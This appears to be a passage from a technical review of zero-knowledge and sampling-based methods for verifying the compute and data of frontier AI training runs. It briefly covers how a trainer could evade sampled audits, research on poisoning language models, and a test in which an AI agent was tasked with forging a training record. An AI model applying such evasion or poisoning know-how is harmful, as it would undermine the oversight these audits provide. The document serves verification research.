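Sable and FlashProve each generate a proof on one GPU. Meta divided the layers among 16 groups of GPUs and each matrix among the 8 GPUs in a group, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different sequences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing proof systems do not model training spread across a cluster in this way.

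In principle, much of the proving work can be split across GPUs. In a sumcheck, each GPU can add up the terms for its own tokens and send only a few numbers per round. Each GPU can also build its own part of a Merkle tree and send only the top hash of that part. The GPUs still have to wait for one another, because each round's random number depends on the messages from all of them.

A rough calculation suggests that network delays would add little to the proving time. If each of the 126 layers needs 20 sumchecks of 40 rounds, proving a training step takes about 100,000 exchanges. Meta reports network delays of up to tens of microseconds. At 50 microseconds per exchange, the delays total about 5 seconds, compared with about 14 minutes to prove the step on 16,384 GPUs. Opening the commitments could require much more communication, since the prover has to combine encoded data from the whole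 table. No one has measured this for a model of Llama's size.

Hardware faults are a less obvious problem. Meta attributes six interruptions of the run to silent data corruption, in which a GPU computes a wrong result without reporting an error. One wrong number in trillions may do no harm to ordinary training, but in a whole-run proof it makes the claim that the step was computed correctly false, so even an honest trainer cannot prove it. If the trainer discovered the error only after the run, they would have to repeat the training from that step or admit a gap in the proof. Repeating each stretch of training soon afterwards to check it would avoid this, but would roughly double the computation needed for the training itself.

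### Combining the proofs

Without recursion, the proofs would be too large to be useful. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB. Even proving only the forward passes for 15.6 trillion tokens would take 3.8 billion such proofs, totaling about 540 petabytes. Checking them at 19 seconds each would take 20 million hours of processor time. A government could afford that, but transferring and storing the proofs would be much harder.

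Solberg has reduced the hashing needed to verify a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million basic operations of the hash function BLAKE3. Proving the equations for one of these operations takes about 2.8 microseconds, so proving them for all 4.2 million would take about 12 seconds, or 13 percent of the time for the original proof. A complete recursive proof would take longer, because it also has to cover the rest of the verifier's work and commit to the values involved. Proofs that cover more tokens would need less of this work per token.

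Recursion would thus add perhaps a few tens of percent to the cost, if the rest of the verifier is not much harder to prove than the hashing. That is small compared with the uncertainty about integer training. But a whole-run proof requires recursion, which depends on software that doesn't exist yet.

### Total cost and delay

Proving the run would take 3.7 billion GPU-hours, but once training is over, different machines can prove different steps at the same time, as in zkDL. On Meta's 16,384 GPUs, the proof would take about 26 years. On 2 million GPUs of the kind Sable uses, it would take about 77 days, almost exactly as long as the training. The total cost would be the same in both cases, apart from changes in hardware prices and the cost of coordinating more machines.

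The AI industry does operate on the scale of two million GPUs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These chips are TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the comparison with H100s is for ordinary AI computation. Sable and FlashProve run on Nvidia GPUs, and no one has shown that TPUs could generate proofs at the same speed.

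If machines prove steps in parallel, each one needs the weights and Adam's running averages from the start of its step. The weights alone take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At four bytes per value, the weights and averages together take up 4.9 terabytes. Storing them for all 1.1 million steps would require more than 5 exabytes, 22 times the capacity of Meta's storage system.

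Saving the state only once every 1,000 steps reduces the storage needed to about 5 petabytes. The trainer would then rerun each 1,000-step interval when the provers reach it, and each rerun would take 1.6 hours on the original cluster. Rerunning every interval once costs as much as a second training run, which adds $100 million, or about 1 percent of the cost of a $9 billion proof.

The recursion method affects the delay more. If each step's proof had to include a check of the previous one, as in Kaizen, and each check took one minute, 1.1 million checks in sequence would take more than two years, however many GPUs were available. Merging the proofs in pairs takes only 21 rounds.

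The proof could also start during training. With about 120 proving GPUs for every training GPU, it would finish soon after the last training step. With fewer, the backlog of unproven steps would grow throughout the run. A regulator who needs an answer before the developer releases the model would have to pay for this capacity or accept a proof of only a sample of the steps.

### How 2026 runs compare

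Llama 3.1 405B is still a useful guide to how much computation a frontier run uses. Kaplan (2026) published data on the training of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. At Sable's speed for one sequence, proving a run of 10²⁶ operations, 2.6 times as many as Meta's run used, would take about 9.6 billion GPU-hours and cost $24 billion.

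Some runs are probably larger. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶.

Regulators are also interested in smaller runs. The EU's threshold for regulation is 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supports lowering the usual threshold of 10²⁶ to match it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Proving a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $2.4 billion at Sable's speed, while the run itself would cost about $26 million at Meta's price per operation.

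These comparisons assume dense pretraining, but many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a fraction of the weights that the prover has to commit to. For a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick and a batch of 16 million tokens, committing to the weights and averages at FlashProve's rate would take about 1.6 percent as long as proving the passes, so the optimizer would still add little to the proving time.

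The cost of the passes themselves is harder to estimate. FlashProve's speed on Maverick would change the estimates little. But Sable took nine times as long per used parameter for a mixture of experts as for a dense model, and that ratio would raise a $9 billion estimate to more than $80 billion. Large training batches should narrow this gap, because each expert would receive many more tokens.

Reinforcement learning could be a bigger obstacle. In this stage, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to backslashN, the 10²⁶ operations include this stage, so part of the total is not pretraining.

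Proving that the model wrote the answers takes one more forward pass over each. This raises the number of operations to prove by a third, from 6 to 8 per parameter and token. If the proof must also show that the trainer followed the agreed rule for choosing among answers, the discarded answers need a forward pass too.

The scores can be much harder to prove. If the model writes software, the score may come from running tests, which can involve any kind of program. a16z crypto's older article put the overhead of general-purpose provers at a million times, so proving one second of testing would take more than 11 days. The trainer could commit to the scores without proving them, but could then invent scores that reward any behaviour. If the model uses the internet during training, a proof can show only that the trainer used a recorded reply, not that a website sent it.

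Verifying a limit based on a model's loss would take far less computation than verifying one based on its training. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. An outcome proof could establish the loss of a committed model. At FlashProve's rate, proving the loss of a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would take about 32 hours on one GPU. However, Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on this loss alone would miss any abilities gained in that stage.

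## The 2026 proposal to prove sampled steps of a frontier run

Proving every step of Llama 3.1 405B's training would cost billions of dollars. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer record every step but prove only a few that an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run, almost all of it for keeping the record. These figures are estimates for a design that nobody has built, though the researchers have measured some of its components.

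The proofs would check the floating-point operations the GPUs performed, so developers would not have to train in integers. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

### Records the trainer cannot change later

Before training, the trainer publishes the Merkle roots (top hashes) of the dataset and the initial weights, along with a hash of a private file that describes the architecture, optimizer, number formats and random seed. The auditor then picks examples from the dataset at random, and the trainer proves one full training step on them. This proof shows that the description matches what the hardware does.

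During training, the GPUs hash six tables of activations per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the root hashes. A chain of hashes links the steps, so the trainer cannot change a step later. The auditor commits in advance to a random seed that determines what will be checked, but reveals it only when the record is complete. A trainer who knew the seed earlier could cheat wherever the auditor was not going to check.

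The trainer could still invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place. To prevent this, separate devices hash the traffic between servers. If the auditor challenges a number that one server sent to another, the trainer must prove that the number appears in both its own record and the devices' record. The devices don't capture traffic within a server, where GPUs usually exchange the parts of a matrix that has been split across them.

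To answer a challenge, the trainer reloads the weights from the start of the step and reruns it. Storing Llama's weights for the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes at two bytes each. Adam's two running averages, at four bytes each, bring the total to about 405 terabytes. That is small next to Meta's storage system, but it covers only about ten minutes of training. The auditor would therefore have to issue challenges every ten minutes, or the trainer would have to save occasional checkpoints and rerun longer stretches.

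### Checking one entry of a matrix product

Sumcheck doesn't work directly on floating-point numbers, because rounding makes their sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Sumcheck doesn't account for this rounding, so it would reject a GPU's correct result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead recompute randomly chosen entries, one operation at a time, in the GPU's order.

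Suppose the auditor challenges the entry in row i and column j of XW, where W is one of Llama's 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. The trainer supplies row i of X, column j of W and the entry itself, and uses Merkle paths to prove that they match the published roots. The trainer then proves that multiplying the row by the column, with the same rounding as on the GPU, gives the recorded entry.

Each multiply-and-add becomes a set of equations about whole numbers, because the proof treats the sign, exponent and leading digits of each number separately. For example, 12 × 2.5 can be written as (1.5 × 2³) × (1.25 × 2¹). Multiplying 1.5 by 1.25 and adding the exponents gives 1.875 × 2⁴, which is 30. Other equations cover adding the product to the running total and rounding the result.

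The researchers estimate about 90 of these equations, or constraints, per multiply-and-add, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. One entry therefore needs about 1.5 million constraints, and the recommended sample of 4,605 entries needs 6.8 billion. If each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, as they assume, proving the sample would take about seven seconds on 1,024 GPUs. GPU models differ in how they group additions and round, so each model would need its own set of constraints.

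A public program performs these checks, and a general-purpose proof system called a zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that the program ran correctly. The program takes the architecture description as a secret input, so the auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Existing provers also reveal the layer sizes.

The trainer can prove the two matrix products of the backward pass in the same way. A lookup table is enough for the activation's derivative, because BF16, the usual 16-bit training format, has only 65,536 possible values. Adam also needs square roots and divisions, which take about 200 constraints each. The detailed budget omits Adam, but even at 2,000 constraints per weight, checking 4,605 weights in each of Llama's 882 large matrices would add only 0.03 percent to the proof of a step.

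How the trainer arranges the Merkle trees matters more. The budget allows about six Merkle paths per sampled entry, so each path has to cover a whole row or column. The forward pass needs columns of W and the backward pass needs rows, so the trainer would need two trees for each table. Otherwise, the proof would need thousands of paths per entry.

Attention gets a weaker check because fast GPU code never stores the table of attention scores. The proof has to recompute all the scores behind each sampled output, so to limit the computation, it covers 500 attention outputs instead of 4,605. If 1 percent of the outputs were wrong, this sample would miss all of them 0.7 percent of the time.

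### What the audit would cost

The largest overhead during training comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same numbers in a rerun. GPUs normally add numbers in an order that can change from run to run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s with and without a fixed order. The fixed order slowed training by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Meta mostly used 8,192-token sequences to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the 8.2 percent figure is the most relevant.

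Meta split individual matrices across GPUs, which these tests did not do. Splitting a matrix requires adding results from different GPUs, and the existing ways to keep those additions in a fixed order reduce bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent for large messages. The researchers say this could add 6 to 10 percent to the time per step, though they expect much of the communication to overlap with computation. They propose custom code to avoid the loss but have not tested it.

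The proposal allows another 0.5 to 1.5 percent for hashing, assuming that better code will lower the 1.6 to 3.3 percent reported for a simpler version. Storage adds less than 0.1 percent.

The cost of proving depends on how much of a step the auditor challenges. The researchers give this example of an audit for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number | Total |
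|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the training budget. But the $14,000 for a full step covers only 2,048 tokens, while most of Llama's steps used 16 million. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking one would take 16 million multiply-and-adds instead of 2,048. With 4,605 entries per matrix, proving a full step would take more than 200 times as many constraints and cost about $3 million. The trainer could avoid most of this added expense by committing to a partial sum for each group of 2,048 tokens and letting the auditor sample those sums, but that would require more hashing.

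### What a random sample catches

If a fraction f of the entries in a table is wrong, the chance that k random entries are all correct is (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 1 percent and k at 4,605, this is about 10⁻²⁰. Isolated errors are much harder to find, because the product XW has 33.5 million entries for 2,048 tokens. If only one is wrong, a random sample of 4,605 entries includes it about once in 7,300 attempts.

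The same formula applies to steps. If 1 percent of the steps are false, checking 459 has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. Checking 1,000 misses them all about 4 times in 100,000. But if only 10 steps in a million are false, checking 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of catching one.

To raise that to 99 percent, the auditor would have to check about 369,000 of the million steps. At $14,000 per step, this would cost $5.2 billion, about as much as the lowest estimates for proving the whole run.

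The example audit is much weaker than a check of 459 full steps, which would cost $6.4 million even at $14,000 each. If 1 percent of the steps are false, the audit's ten full-step proofs have only about a 10 percent chance of catching one. The value of the 10,000 cheaper proofs depends on how the trainer cheats. If the trainer uses undeclared data in some steps but records everything after the input correctly, the matrix products are all correct, and only a challenge to the input reveals the problem.

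### Which claims tolerate missed steps

Sampling suits a limit on total compute because a trainer can hide a large amount of compute only by cheating on a large scale. If the trainer used a larger model than declared, the model's weight matrices would not match the committed description. Extra steps would cause extra traffic between servers, which the auditor could count without any proof.

If the trainer used α times as much data as declared, Q random checks of the inputs would catch this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99 percent chance of catching it takes two checks if the trainer used ten times the declared data, and 49 if they used 10 percent more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verifying a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

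The limit would apply only to monitored machines, though. The researchers leave for future work a proof that the initial weights were random, so a developer could still start from weights trained elsewhere. Cankaya also argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that total compute reveals too little about compliance with other rules, such as a ban on particular uses of AI.

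Sampling can also support a claim that the run contained no long forbidden phase. If reinforcement learning took up 1 percent of the steps, 459 full checks would probably find it.

A claim that no step used a poisoned batch is different, because one such step makes it false. In a run of 1.1 million steps, 1,000 checks would have about a 0.09 percent chance of finding a single false step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research showing that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of examples. In a longer run, the same number of poisoned examples affects a smaller share of the steps, so a fixed number of checks is less likely to find them.

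Checking at every step that the recorded inputs belong to the dataset wouldn't solve the problem, though it would take fairly little computation. The trainer could still record the declared inputs and feed others to the network. The false calculation would then be in the first layer, and the auditor would have to challenge that layer in the right step to catch it.

Cankaya points out that an audit deters cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

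### The saving of five orders of magnitude

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead of 2 to 10 percent as about five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate of 500,000 times. That estimate, which is far too high even for zkLLM, is for proving an entire computation, whereas their figure is for recording every step and proving very few of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new method can produce the same proof with less overhead.

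The researchers also calculate that sampling entries reduces the proof of one step by a factor of about 100,000, from 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. The figure for the complete proof seems too high. A training step takes three multiply-and-adds per parameter and token, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for 405 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens. At 90 constraints per multiply-and-add, a complete proof would take 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, so sampling reduces the work by a factor of about 8,600. The factor would be larger for larger batches.

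The proposal is practical because it proves so few steps. Each proof still takes a lot of compute, since it checks floating-point operations one by one. At the assumed proving rate, a full-step challenge for 2,048 tokens takes about 7,200 GPU-hours. At Sable's speed, a complete integer proof of a step with 16 million tokens would take about 3,750 GPU-hours.

If developers could train in integers, an auditor could sample steps and have the trainer prove every entry in each one for about $9,400. Sable's proofs would first have to be made zero-knowledge and extended to cover training.

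### Backpropagation above a million parameters

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with at least a million parameters. This is wrong as a general statement, because Kaizen and zkDL both proved training steps for networks with about 10 million parameters. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write more precisely that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use.

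The provers that Xia and colleagues measured work on integer or fixed-point versions of the models, which avoids the rounding problem described above. The prover in the June proposal has to reproduce every rounding the GPU performs. Its first target is a million-parameter transformer whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. The researchers consider this the riskiest of their 13 open problems, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

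Two other problems are critical to the schedule. The first is writing attention code that always adds numbers in the same order and slows training by less than 5 percent. The second is working out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the model, which depends on the communication software's settings. The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The protocol would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.

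Faulty hardware could also make an honest trainer fail an audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between about 100 and 1,000 silent computing errors in a run of this size. If 120 of Llama's 1.1 million steps contained such an error, a sample of 1,000 steps would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of those steps. The trainer's rerun would then not match the recorded roots. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how to determine whether a mismatch was caused by an error or by cheating.

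One of the three researchers has since applied for funding to develop the protocols, with limits on pretraining compute as the first goal. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are secure but too expensive, or affordable but vulnerable to attack.

### Replaying updates instead of proving them

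Liu and Sharma have built a working system that replays randomly chosen updates on the trainer's own hardware, which avoids most of the computation that proofs require. The software records fingerprints of the data, weights and optimizer state at every update, then repeats about 1 percent of the updates and compares the results. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system can keep the data and training method private, but it relies on weaker security assumptions than a zero-knowledge proof. Because the trainer controls the machine, the verifier has to trust that the trainer cannot forge or alter the obfuscated program that signs the record. Liu and Sharma tested this by giving an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record. The agent failed, but they did not commission a full professional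 security audit. The system also has the same statistical limit as sampled proofs. If ten updates were false, it would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time.
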